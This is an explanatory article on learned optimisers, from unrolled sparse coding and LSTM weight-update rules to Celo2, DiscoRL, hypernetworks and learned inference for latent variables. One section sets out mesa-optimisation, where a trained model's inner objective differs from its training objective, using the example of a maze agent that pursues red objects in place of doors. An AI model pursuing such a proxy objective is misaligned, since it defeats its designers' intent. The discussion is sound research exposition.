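# Learned optimisers that update a network's own activations, and what they show about inner optimisation

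## Weights, activations and the idea of an optimiser inside a network

An optimiser is a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers step by step to reduce some measure of error or increase some measure of success. In machine learning, it is usually a separate program that engineers run on a neural network until the network performs well, then switch off before the network is used. But part of the trained network's own computation can also be an optimisation. The network can hold a provisional answer, a plan or a small model of its input data in its internal numbers, and improve it several times before producing an output.

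Some networks optimise their own activations because engineers built the procedure in. In others, training produced the update rule, which researchers call a learned optimiser. AI safety researchers have followed this work closely because a trained system might optimise for something other than the objective its makers trained it on.

### Weights, activations and gradient descent

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in *Algorithm Unrolling*, give the standard form of a layer, which in compact notation is

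xₗ₊₁ = σ(W xₗ + b)

The matrix W and the list b are the layer's weights. (Strictly, b holds "biases", but the difference doesn't matter here.) The function σ is a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The lists xₗ and xₗ₊₁ are activations, the numbers that the network computes from a particular input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

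A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of activations, called the hidden state, from each element to the next. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, point out that after training, only the hidden state of an ordinary recurrent network still changes over time. Anything the network learns about a new task while it runs must therefore be stored in the hidden state.

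Training itself is mostly some version of gradient descent. Engineers choose a loss L, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The gradient ∇L records, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. The optimiser moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction, and repeats:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

Here θ stands for the numbers being adjusted, k counts the steps, and η, the learning rate, scales the steps. An update rule is a formula like this one, which turns the current state and an error signal into the next state. For example, if θ is a single number and the loss is (θ − 3)², the gradient is 2(θ − 3). With a learning rate of 0.25 and a starting value of θ = 0, successive steps give 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on towards 3, where the loss is zero.

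θ need not be the weights of anything. It can be any set of numbers on which a loss depends smoothly, and a network's own activations are such a set.

### From a loop to a stack of layers

Gradient descent is a loop that repeats the same instruction. Writing out its first N passes one after another gives a sequence of steps, each of which takes the previous state and computes a slightly better one. This sequence has the same structure as a stack of layers. Engineers call the conversion unrolling, and according to Monga and colleagues, a pass through the resulting network amounts to running the algorithm a finite number of times.

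The earliest example they give, by Gregor and LeCun, concerns sparse coding, the problem of describing a signal y as a mixture of just a few patterns from a large dictionary D. A classical algorithm for this keeps a list x of how much of each pattern to use, and updates it by

xₖ₊₁ = S(xₖ − (1/μ) Dᵀ(D xₖ − y))

The expression inside the brackets is a gradient step on the squared error between y and its reconstruction Dx. The function S then shrinks every entry towards zero and sets the small ones to zero. Multiplying out the brackets gives a matrix times xₖ plus a term that depends on the signal, and S applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Each step is therefore a network layer that updates a list of activations. Gregor and LeCun stacked a fixed number of these layers and adjusted the matrices by ordinary training. The trained network reached a given level of performance about 20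 times faster than an accelerated version of the handwritten algorithm.

Once training has changed the matrices, however, the layers may no longer take gradient steps on the original error. *Learned iterative networks* (2025) treats the handwritten scheme only as a blueprint for the architecture, and does not require the scheme to converge. The fact that a network was built as an unrolled optimiser is therefore weak evidence that it is still one after training.

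Networks that nobody designed as optimisers can also resemble them. Many modern networks have residual connections, so each block adds something to the activations it receives instead of replacing them: hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + F(hₗ). If F is −η∇L, this is the gradient descent formula. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) measured the match in image classifiers by comparing the direction of each block's F with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. On average the two pointed in opposing directions, as they should if the blocks followed gradient descent. The effect was strongest in the later blocks. In some of the networks, the early blocks changed the activations drastically, and removing one of them made accuracy collapse.

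This regularity is real, but we should expect it in any network that works, because to first order any small change that lowers a loss must have a component opposite to the gradient. The researchers also computed the gradient using the correct label, which a classifier doesn't have when it is in use. The finding that activations tend to move downhill on the training loss therefore doesn't show that the network computes a loss of its own and descends it.

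### Inner and outer loops

Most of the systems in this field have two learning processes, one inside the other. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of telling animals apart from very few pictures. Cats against dogs is one task, cats against horses another, and with only ten images of each animal no ordinary network could learn either from scratch. The inner loop learns a single task from its handful of examples. The outer loop runs over many tasks and adjusts whatever they have in common, so that the inner loop does well on examples it has not yet seen. Written as a formula, the outer loop looks for the shared settings φ that minimise

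average over tasks i of Lᵢ(θᵢ′(φ))

where θᵢ′(φ) is what the inner loop arrives at on task i when it starts from φ, and Lᵢ is the loss on that task's held-out data.

When the inner loop changes weights, it is usually gradient descent that an engineer wrote, but it can also leave the weights unchanged. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network whose fixed weights encode a learning algorithm and whose activations hold that algorithm's progress on the current task.

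Fast weights fall between these two arrangements. They multiply activations as weights do, but they are reset for each input sequence and change while the network processes it. In the usual design, as Irie and Gershman describe it, a slow network whose weights are fixed after training updates the weights of a fast network at every step.

Several of the later cases are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or other units) and keeps a list of activations for each. Its central operation, self-attention, lets tokens draw on one another. From each token the layer computes three lists of numbers with three weight matrices: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens that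 this token can see, turns the resulting scores into positive proportions that add up to one (the softmax), and uses those proportions to average the values. Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out. The output for token t is then

yₜ = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ) qₜ

and the sum in brackets is a matrix that gains one term with each new token. It is a set of fast weights, as Irie and Gershman show.

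In-context learning means getting better at a task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 typically received 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in its input. The paper used the term for the model's inner loop, which it described as a product of ordinary language training. Later work often reserved the term for transformers trained to predict the next token. *Nested Learning* (2025) again uses the broad sense of any model that adapts to a given context, which also covers the recurrent agents of Duan and colleagues. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms of in-context learning in large language models as largely unknown.

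### When the model is itself an optimiser

An inner loop can adapt without being an optimiser. The usual definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of options (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Planning algorithms meet this definition. Ordinary learning algorithms do too, because they search through possible settings of the weights, so moving in small steps from one candidate to a slightly better one counts as search.

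The definition concerns what happens inside a system and deliberately ignores what the system achieves. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, an image classifier has been heavily optimised for low error but generally performs no optimisation itself.

The example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. Filan was arguing against definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would have been without the system. Bottle caps meet those definitions. Filan adds his liver as a more complicated example, in case a cap seems too simple to count. Without his liver he would be dead and his bank balance far lower, yet nobody would call the liver an optimiser of bank balances. He wanted a definition that people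 could check by reading an algorithm, partly so that they wouldn't have to run a dangerous one to find out. He later wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced such a definition. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger also called optimisation notoriously hard to define.

The hardest part of the definition to apply is "explicitly represented". In the toy example above, the gradient step with its numbers filled in is θₖ₊₁ = 0.5 θₖ + 1.5. A network that halves a number and adds 1.5 is therefore doing exact gradient descent on the loss (θ − 3)², but it never computes the squared error. Whether it explicitly represents its objective depends on whether one counts the halving and the addition as a representation of that loss. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in trained networks, and is one reason people can agree on what a network computes but disagree on whether it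 meets the definition.

Hubinger and colleagues also named the two levels. The base optimiser is the training process, usually gradient descent, and the base objective is the criterion it trains the model on. If the trained model itself runs an optimisation algorithm, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion its own search uses is the mesa-objective. They chose "mesa", which they gloss as Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta". "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

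Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, so the two can differ. The paper gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things earn the same reward throughout training. If the doors are later blue and some other objects are red, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

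Mesa-optimisation is easy to confuse with meta-optimisation, in which the task is itself optimisation. The paper's example of meta-optimisation is *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz et al., 2016), which trained a recurrent network to update another network's weights. Mesa-optimisation can arise in any task, when a model learns to run an optimisation because doing so helps with something else, such as getting through a maze.

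### A footnote from 2019

*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests early on that a neural network could run a planning algorithm, predicting the outcomes of possible plans and searching for those that lead to some desired result. A footnote explains why this seemed possible with existing methods. It first describes two agents that engineers designed to optimise internally. TreeQN plans by searching a tree of predicted future states, and the agent in *Universal Planning Networks* (2018) improves a plan by gradient descent during the forward pass. The footnote then cites Andrychowicz and colleagues and Duan and colleagues, whose results show that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms. An agent like a Universal Planning Network might therefore be learned in its entirety, including its internal optimisation steps, if the space of possible models is expressive enough.

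No experiment supported that last step. The networks of Andrychowicz and colleagues were explicitly trained to optimise. Duan and colleagues scored their agents on total reward over several attempts at the same unfamiliar environment, which rewards fast learning almost directly. Hubinger and colleagues judged this second line of research the closest thing to mesa-optimisation that existed in 2019, but neither result shows that a network trained merely to act or predict well would develop an inner optimiser unprompted. They also gave a reason to doubt that it would. Gradient descent changes a model in small steps, and a large part of an optimisation algorithm may have to be in place before any of it improves performance. They expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and thought that seeing it sooner would probably require an artificial set-up made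 for the purpose.

Researchers have since built many such set-ups, and the results are hard to compare without asking the same three questions of each. Does the process update another network's weights, the network's own activations, or a set of fast weights? Is its objective the one the outer loop trained on, or a different one? Did a person design the update rule, or did training find it? In ordinary training, an engineer chooses a rule that updates the weights to reduce the training loss. The unrolled sparse coder's rule is partly designed and partly learned, because Gregor and LeCun fixed the form of each step and training filled in the matrices. The origin of the rule also determines how a case bears on the footnote. A built-in rule can show that a network benefits from optimising while it runs, but only a learned rule can show that training can find one.

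## A recurrent network trained to update another network's weights

Few engineers train networks with plain gradient descent. Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, which speeds up movement in a consistent direction. RMSprop divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, and Adam, long the default choice, does both. People designed these rules by hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues wanted to learn the rule through training instead. They argued that a rule can do better only by specialising, so it should be fitted to one class of problems and exploit what those problems have in common.

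### The rule and how it is trained

The learned rule changes the weights θ of a target network by adding an update at every step t:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ

Gradient descent is the special case in which gₜ is −η∇f(θₜ), where f is the target network's loss. Andrychowicz and colleagues took gₜ from a second network, m, which has weights φ of its own and carries a state hₜ from one step to the next:

(gₜ, hₜ₊₁) = m(∇f(θₜ), hₜ, φ)

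The learned optimiser, m, is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its state is kept at each step. The state can store a history of gradients, which an update rule needs to do anything like momentum.

A single recurrent network that took all the gradients as input at once would need an enormous state, even for a target with only tens of thousands of weights. The researchers therefore used a small LSTM, with two layers of 20 hidden units, and ran a separate copy of it for each weight. All the copies share the parameters φ, but each keeps its own state, so two weights with different gradient histories can get different updates from the same rule. RMSprop and Adam also update each weight separately.

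The outer loop adjusts φ to reduce the target's loss, summed over a run of T steps and averaged over many problems f:

L(φ) = average over f of [ f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_T) ]

Andrychowicz and colleagues weighted the loss at every step equally, although an engineer would usually care only about the last term, the loss at the end of training. Equal weighting let them train on 20-step pieces of 100-step runs. If only the last term had counted, the outer loop could have learned nothing from part of a run. The sum also rewards quick early progress, even if some slower rule would finish with a lower loss. The team adjusted φ with Adam, a hand-designed optimiser.

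A change in φ alters θ₁, and therefore the gradient at θ₁, which is the input to the next update. Accounting for this effect in the outer loop would require second derivatives of f. To avoid computing them, the researchers also treated each gradient as if it did not depend on φ.

### Two steps by hand

A one-number problem shows what the shortcut costs. Let f(θ) = θ²/2, so that the gradient at θ is θ itself, and start from θ₀ = 1. Replace the LSTM with a rule that has a single parameter, the step size φ, so that gₜ = −φθₜ. With φ = 0.1, two steps give

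θ₁ = 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9

θ₂ = 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81

L = 0.9²/2 + 0.81²/2 = 0.405 + 0.328 = 0.733

The outer loop needs to know how L changes with φ. Since θ₁ = 1 − φ, its derivative is −1. For the second step, write ∇₁ for the gradient at θ₁, so that θ₂ = θ₁ − φ∇₁. Then

dθ₂/dφ = dθ₁/dφ − ∇₁ − φ × d∇₁/dφ = −1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −1.8

dL/dφ = θ₁ × dθ₁/dφ + θ₂ × dθ₂/dφ = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−1.8) = −2.358

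The negative sign means a larger step size would lower the summed loss, so the outer loop should raise φ. The size gives the rate of change, so raising φ from 0.1 to 0.11 lowers L by roughly 0.023.

Dropping the path removes the last term of dθ₂/dφ, the +0.1. The derivative of θ₂ becomes −1.9, and

dL/dφ = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−1.9) = −2.439

The shortcut's derivative would also lead the outer loop to raise φ, but it overstates the benefit by about 3%. It ignores the fact that a bigger first step lands closer to the minimum, where the slope is gentler, so the second step is shorter. In this example the two derivatives have the same sign at every φ and are both zero at φ = 1, the step size that reaches the minimum in one move, so the outer loop would settle at the same φ with either one. This is not guaranteed for a real network's loss, where the missing term depends on curvature that varies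 from place to place.

### What transferred and what did not

The first test used random quadratic functions of ten variables, f(θ) = ‖Wθ − y‖², with new W and y for every problem. The learned rule clearly beat ordinary gradient descent, RMSprop, Adam and Nesterov's accelerated gradient (a form of momentum), although the researchers had tuned each one's learning rate.

Next they trained a rule on a small classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with one hidden layer of 20 units. Over 100 steps it beat the same competitors by a wide margin, and it stayed ahead when they ran it for 200. It also worked on networks it had not been trained on, one with 40 hidden units and one with two hidden layers. But the rule failed when they replaced the sigmoid units, which squash their input smoothly into the range from 0 to 1, with ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero.

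A learned rule of this kind can work on ReLU networks if it is trained on them, which the MNIST rule was not. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a rule trained on a convolutional network that used ReLU throughout reduced the loss much faster than the hand-designed rules. It used two LSTMs, one for the convolutional layers and one for the fully connected layers, because a single shared rule wasn't good enough for both. A version trained on only some of the classes did almost as well on the others.

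Gradient descent with a small enough step reduces any smooth loss. A learned rule has no such guarantee, and it works only to the extent that new problems resemble the ones it was trained on. The failure with ReLU was a failure of competence, though, because the researchers fixed the objective. At each step their code computed the gradient of f and passed it to the LSTM, and training determined only how the LSTM used that gradient to reduce f.

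### Looking inside a learned rule

How the LSTM works is not obvious from its few thousand weights. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained similar recurrent rules on four tasks and analysed how they worked. The tasks were linear regression, the Rosenbrock function (a standard test function with a curved valley), a toy classification problem and a convolutional MNIST classifier with 82,250 weights. On each task, the learned rule had a lower average loss than momentum, RMSprop and Adam, whose settings the researchers had picked from 2,500 random combinations. On linear regression, momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run, while the learned rule reduced it mostly early, as one would expect of a rule trained on average loss.

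One way to see what a learned update rule does is to freeze its state and plot the update it would make against the gradient it receives. For gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and RMSprop changes its slope. A learned rule's plots can be compared directly with these, however complicated its state is.

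To see how the state itself changes, the researchers looked for fixed points, states that the recurrent network stays in as long as its input doesn't change. Close to a fixed point the network is approximately linear, and its behaviour splits into separate modes, each of which follows

vₖ₊₁ = βvₖ + αg + constant

This is the formula for momentum, apart from the constant. The factor β sets how much of the old velocity v is kept, and α is a learning rate. The derivatives of the network's state update at the fixed point determine both.

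Most of the learned rules had one or two dominant modes of this kind. The best evidence comes from a rule for linear regression that performed exactly as well as momentum. Its one dominant mode had the same β and α as the best hand-tuned momentum, and running that mode alone reproduced the full network's behaviour almost perfectly. With further training, the rule outperformed momentum.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found clipping, and its strength depended on the task. On linear regression, nearly all gradients fell in the straight part of the update curve, while on the Rosenbrock function a fair number were large enough to reach the part where the curve flattens. The rules for linear regression and MNIST had learned a schedule in which the learning rate rises and later falls. Their state drifted towards its fixed point even when the gradient was zero. This drift did not change the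 weights, but it changed how strongly the rule would respond to the next gradient. All the rules lowered their learning rate after large gradients, much as RMSprop does, but by a different mechanism. In the first three tasks, a run of large gradients pulled the state towards other fixed points, where the update curve is shallower.

For large gradients, the MNIST rule's update curve bends back instead of levelling off, so a larger gradient produces a smaller update. This happened in several training runs with different random seeds, and the researchers could not say what purpose it served. The rule used different learning rates for different layers, but they stressed that this was only a correlation, since the rule might have been responding to something else that varies with depth. They also could not explain how the separate mechanisms fit together into one algorithm.

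Another approach is to alter a learned rule's input and see whether its output gets worse. *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (Debnath and Roy Choudhury, 2026) does this with a network that takes a short list of past attempts and their scores, without any gradients, and proposes the next attempt. On CartPole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the network averaged a best score of 410.9 with its full history but 321.4 with only the best attempt so far. On MountainCar, another control task, removing the history made no measurable difference. The network never outperformed CMA-ES, a well-established evolutionary search method, and the paper recommends it only as an instrument for studying learned optimisers.

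### Learned rules against hand-designed ones

For years, learned rules took too much compute to train and were too unreliable outside their training problems for most engineers to use. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO, a learned optimiser that Google researchers built in 2022, took 4,000 TPU-months to train, about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, and still did not work well on models with more than 600 million weights.

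The compute needed to train an update rule has since fallen sharply. *Celo* (2025) trained a rule in 24 GPU-hours and compared it with 15 hand-designed optimisers on 17 unfamiliar tasks. Celo2, a small network with two layers of eight units, needed 4.5 GPU-hours. It was trained only on classifiers of 8-by-8-pixel images, but it stayed stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than anything in its training. Moudgil and colleagues achieved this partly by having the learned rule supply only the pattern of each update, while a fixed formula sets the overall size and the user picks the learning rate.

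The outer loop has changed as well. Derivatives through long runs tend to explode or vanish, so Celo2 and related optimisers instead perturb φ randomly in opposite directions, run the inner loop with each value and compare the losses. The example above shows why this can work. The summed loss is 0.75692 with φ = 0.09 and 0.70976 with φ = 0.11. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives a slope of −2.358, which is the full derivative, without computing second derivatives or dropping a path.

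Hand-designed rules have improved too. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, treats the weights in a matrix as unrelated numbers, just as the LSTM of 2016 did. Muon, a newer rule, takes the momentum of the whole matrix and adjusts it so that the step has a similar size in every direction. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Muon is roughly twice as compute-efficient as AdamW when pretraining models with billions of weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with it.

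Celo2 uses a matrix step taken from Muon. In one test on a language model with 124 million weights, the two optimisers differed only in the input to that step, which was momentum in Muon and the learned network's output in Celo2. The final loss was 3.35636 with Muon and 3.35588 with Celo2, so the learned network matched momentum, but it's hard to claim that it did better.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, did better by changing how Celo2 is trained. If every training run starts with a fresh network, the rule is trained mostly on the early stages and little on the later ones, where learned rules tend to go wrong. They therefore restarted many runs from saved states at the point where progress had previously stopped. They also trained the rule to imitate Muon at first, then gradually let it differ. The resulting rule beat AdamW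 on every task they tried. It also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but lost to it at 1.3 billion. They write that their rules carry over to larger models less well than good hand-designed ones do, and that hand-designed optimisers remain the dominant choice in practice.

### Learned rules in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, researchers have also used training to find the loss itself. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, DiscoRL, in which each agent outputs its choice of action and some extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes these outputs and the rewards as input and sets the targets that the agent trains towards. Hundreds of agents learn in parallel in different environments, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network so that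 they earn more reward.

The first version, trained on 57 Atari games, also worked on two collections of games it had not been trained on. A later version, Disco103, was trained on those collections as well. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that Disco103 can match or beat human-designed rules on Atari, Procgen and Crafter. Crafter is the only one of the three that was not in its training, so that result is better evidence that the rule is general. It is an open question whether a rule found with single agents still works when a teammate is learning at the same time.

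A DiscoRL agent reduces a loss that no person wrote, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their LSTM optimiser the gradient of a loss they had written themselves. This difference matters for inner optimisation because what each DiscoRL agent directly trains towards is itself a product of training, although reward is still the criterion of the outer loop. Oh and colleagues examined the extra predictions and found that they carried information about coming events, such as large rewards and how random the agent's own behaviour was about to become.

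Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, replaced the games with sixteen randomly generated neural environments, but could not yet tell whether longer training would produce a competitive rule. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches for update rules written as executable programs. A person can read these programs line by line, which would make them much easier to interpret than a neural rule.

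### Writing the whole change at once

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is weights, or changes to weights, for another network. Several groups now use one to adapt a language model without any training run. It usually writes a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a compact change to a weight matrix expressed as the product of two thin matrices. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, generated such changes from a description of a task. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) the input is a document c, and the outer loop trains the hypernetwork H to minimise

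KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) ), with θ′ = θ + H(c)

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. On the left is the original model answering a question x with the document in its prompt, and on the right the altered model answering without it. The hypernetwork has 309 million trainable weights and needs one forward pass per document. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the altered model reached 82.5% of the score that the original gets with the text in front of it.

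Cohen and Shapira (2026), in *Can we compress backpropagation into a model?*, trained their network on thousands of tasks, each paired with the LoRA that gradient descent had found for it. Given a one-paragraph description of a new task, the network raised a small language model's score on 59 of 75 benchmarks and lowered it on 8, compared with putting the same paragraph in the prompt. When both methods had the same 16 labelled examples, the network beat an ordinarily trained LoRA on 24 benchmarks and did worse on 14. Its most striking gain, from 50.0% to 91.1%, was on picking which of two sentences defies common sense, where the original model scored at chance. The researchers say the network works by correcting habits that hurt the model's performance, such as a preference for one answer option, so the model may not have learned any common sense from the paragraph.

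These hypernetworks lack most of what made the LSTM an optimiser. The LSTM received an error signal at every step and improved θ repeatedly, whereas a hypernetwork changes the weights in one step. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which generates a separate change for every query, states that its method uses no objective and no iterative optimisation when the model is in use. The search all happened earlier, in the outer loop, as with the bottle cap. The changes also look unlike those made by gradient descent. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that the changes a hypernetwork generates for different documents point in similar directions, whereas those found by fine-tuning are nearly perpendicular to one another. *vSFT* (2026) restores the loop by calling the hypernetwork repeatedly, so that an agent's weights change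 each time a supervisor comments on its work.

### When θ is not a weight

Andrychowicz and colleagues had already used their rule on something other than weights in 2016. In their last experiment, θ was the pixels of a picture, and f measured how well the picture matched the content of a photograph and the style of a painting. The LSTM adjusted the pixels while the weights of the network that computed f stayed fixed. It had trained on a single style and on pictures of 12,288 numbers each, but it also did well with a new style and pictures four times that size.

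The update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ is the same whether θ holds weights or pixel brightnesses. Each copy of the LSTM receives the gradient for one number and returns an amount to add to it. That number can also be an activation, so a learned rule can refine a model's provisional guess about a single image without changing the model's trained weights.

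## Learned optimisers for latent variables

Many models estimate latent variables, which are quantities that their input doesn't contain directly, such as the clean picture behind a noisy one or a short code that summarises an image. A program can estimate them by gradient steps, starting afresh for each input. The estimate is a list of activations, and the trained weights stay fixed while it improves. Two papers, from 2017 and 2018, replaced the handwritten step with a trained network, much as Andrychowicz and colleagues had done for weight updates.

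### Restoring an image

A camera or scanner often records less than we want to know. In the simplest case the measurement is

y = Ax + n

where x is the true image, A is a known operation such as blurring or dropping pixels, and n is random noise. If y has fewer numbers than x, many different images fit it equally well. The usual remedy is to look for the image that maximises log p(y | x) + log p(x). The likelihood p(y | x) is high when x would have produced the measurement, and the prior p(x) is high when x looks like a plausible image. Gradient ascent on the sum is

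xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γ [∇ log p(y | xₜ) + ∇ log p(xₜ)]

With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the likelihood gradient is Aᵀ(y − Axₜ)/σ², the same kind of correction that Gregor and LeCun's sparse coder makes. Someone still has to choose the step size γ and write a formula for what natural images look like, which is much harder.

Putzky and Welling (2017), in *Recurrent Inference Machines for Solving Inverse Problems*, left both jobs to a recurrent network. Written in the notation of the 2016 rule, their update is

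(gₜ, sₜ₊₁) = m(∇ log p(y | xₜ), xₜ, sₜ, φ)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + gₜ

The image estimate x replaces the weights θ, and s is the network's memory. Unlike the LSTM of 2016, the network also receives the current estimate, and its convolutional layers let each pixel's step depend on the surrounding pixels. Engineers still supply the likelihood, including A, and ordinary code computes its gradient at every step. The outer loop runs the network for a number of steps and adjusts φ to bring the estimates closer to the true image.

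The formula no longer contains the prior's gradient, so any prior information about images must be in φ. Suppose a picture has only two pixels and the measurement is the sum of their brightnesses, y = 8, with σ² = 1. Starting from (0, 0), the likelihood gradient is (8, 8), because brightening either pixel improves the fit equally. Gradient ascent on the likelihood alone settles at (4, 4). But if the first pixel was three times as bright as the second in every training picture, a learned rule can multiply the two gradients by 0.75 and 0.25 and reach (6, 2) in a single step. Both answers fit the measurement perfectly, so the preference for (6, 2) comes from training and not from the handwritten likelihood.

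A recurrent inference machine therefore receives the gradient of the likelihood, but training scores it on how close its estimate is to the truth. Its designers specified both quantities, but the trained network need not increase the likelihood if a different update brings the estimate closer to the truth. *Recurrent Inference Machine for Medical Image Registration* (2024), which adapts the method to aligning medical scans, calls the training criterion the "outer loss" to distinguish it from the quantity that supplies the gradient.

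Putzky and Welling reported then state-of-the-art results on removing noise from images and on super-resolution, which means recovering detail from a low-resolution picture. Good scores on these tasks don't by themselves show how much of the success came from better steps and how much from the prior the network had learned.

### The evidence lower bound

The second system works on a generative model, which describes how data might arise from latent variables. For handwritten digits, the latent variable z might be a code of 64 numbers that captures features such as slant and thickness. The model has a prior p(z), the distribution of codes before anyone has seen an image x, and a decoder network, which turns a code into an image and so defines p(x | z).

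Given an image x, we want the posterior p(z | x), the distribution of codes that could have produced it. Computing it exactly is out of reach for most decoders. Variational inference instead picks a simple distribution q, usually a Gaussian with a mean μ and a variance for each number in the code, and adjusts these settings, together called λ, to maximise

L(λ) = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

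The expectation E_q averages over codes drawn from q, so this term is high when those codes reconstruct the image well. The KL term penalises q for moving away from the prior. L also equals log p(x) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)). Statisticians call log p(x) the evidence. Since KL is never negative, L can't exceed the evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. The evidence doesn't depend on λ, so adjusting λ to raise L brings q closer to the true posterior.

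Consider a code of one number with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and a decoder that simply adds noise of variance 1. The gradient of L with respect to μ is then

(x − μ) − μ

The term in brackets pulls the estimate towards the data, and −μ pulls it back towards the prior. For x = 2, the two terms balance at μ = 1, which gradient ascent approaches.

Repeating this for every image is slow. The variational autoencoder, the best-known model of this kind, instead trains a second network, the encoder, to output λ in one pass. Researchers call this amortised inference because the work of learning to infer is shared across all the examples. In the toy problem, an encoder that halves x would be perfect, but with a deep decoder the encoder's answer usually falls short of the best λ. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) plots this shortfall for a model of digits with a two-number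 code. The encoder gave a reasonable estimate, and gradient ascent found a better one after many steps.

### A network that refines the code

Their proposal keeps the loop and trains the step:

λₜ₊₁ = f(∇L(λₜ), λₜ, φ)

Gradient ascent is the special case in which f returns λₜ plus a fixed multiple of the gradient, and the additive update of 2016 is another special case. Marino and colleagues had the network output a proposed new λ and, for each number in it, a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to keep. This worked better and more stably than adding an update. Their networks carried no memory between steps apart from λ. Recurrent versions gave similar results, so a good learned rule evidently does not need a history of gradients.

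The outer loop sums the derivatives of L over the steps and uses Adam to adjust φ and the decoder's weights together. The bound L is therefore both the inner objective and the training criterion, unlike in the recurrent inference machine. The formula for L is hand-written, but the decoder inside it changes throughout training, so the step network has to adapt to a changing objective. The researchers found this to be the main difficulty in training the step network.

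The learned rule was trained for 16 steps per image on MNIST and compared with gradient ascent, momentum, RMSprop and Adam, each using the best of seven learning rates. It converged faster and to better values of L, and it still outperformed the others when compared by elapsed time instead of steps. Its estimates also stayed stable over hundreds of steps, though they did not necessarily keep improving. The decoder had been trained alongside the learned rule, which may have given the rule an advantage.

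They also compared pairs of complete models, using the same decoder architecture within each pair. The image models used 5 refinement steps, and the news story model used 10. Lower values are better in every row. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.

| Data and measure | One-pass encoder | Learned refinement |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one level of latent variables (nats) | 84.14 | 83.84 |
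| MNIST, two levels (nats) | 82.63 | 82.46 |
| CIFAR-10, one level (bits per input number) | 5.823 | 5.64 |
| CIFAR-10, two levels (bits per input number) | 5.565 | 5.456 |
| RCV1 news stories (perplexity) | 323 | 285 |

The gains on images are small, and they cost extra computation. On text the improvement is about 12%.

One variant receives the error in the reconstructed image and the distance of the code from the prior's mean, both scaled by the relevant variances, instead of the gradient. Computing the gradient from these errors would require multiplying the image error by a matrix that records how each pixel responds to each number in the code. The network has to learn a substitute for that calculation. With few steps, this variant performed better than the one that received gradients. Its first step is equivalent to an ordinary encoder, because at a fixed starting point the error is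 only a shifted and rescaled copy of the image.

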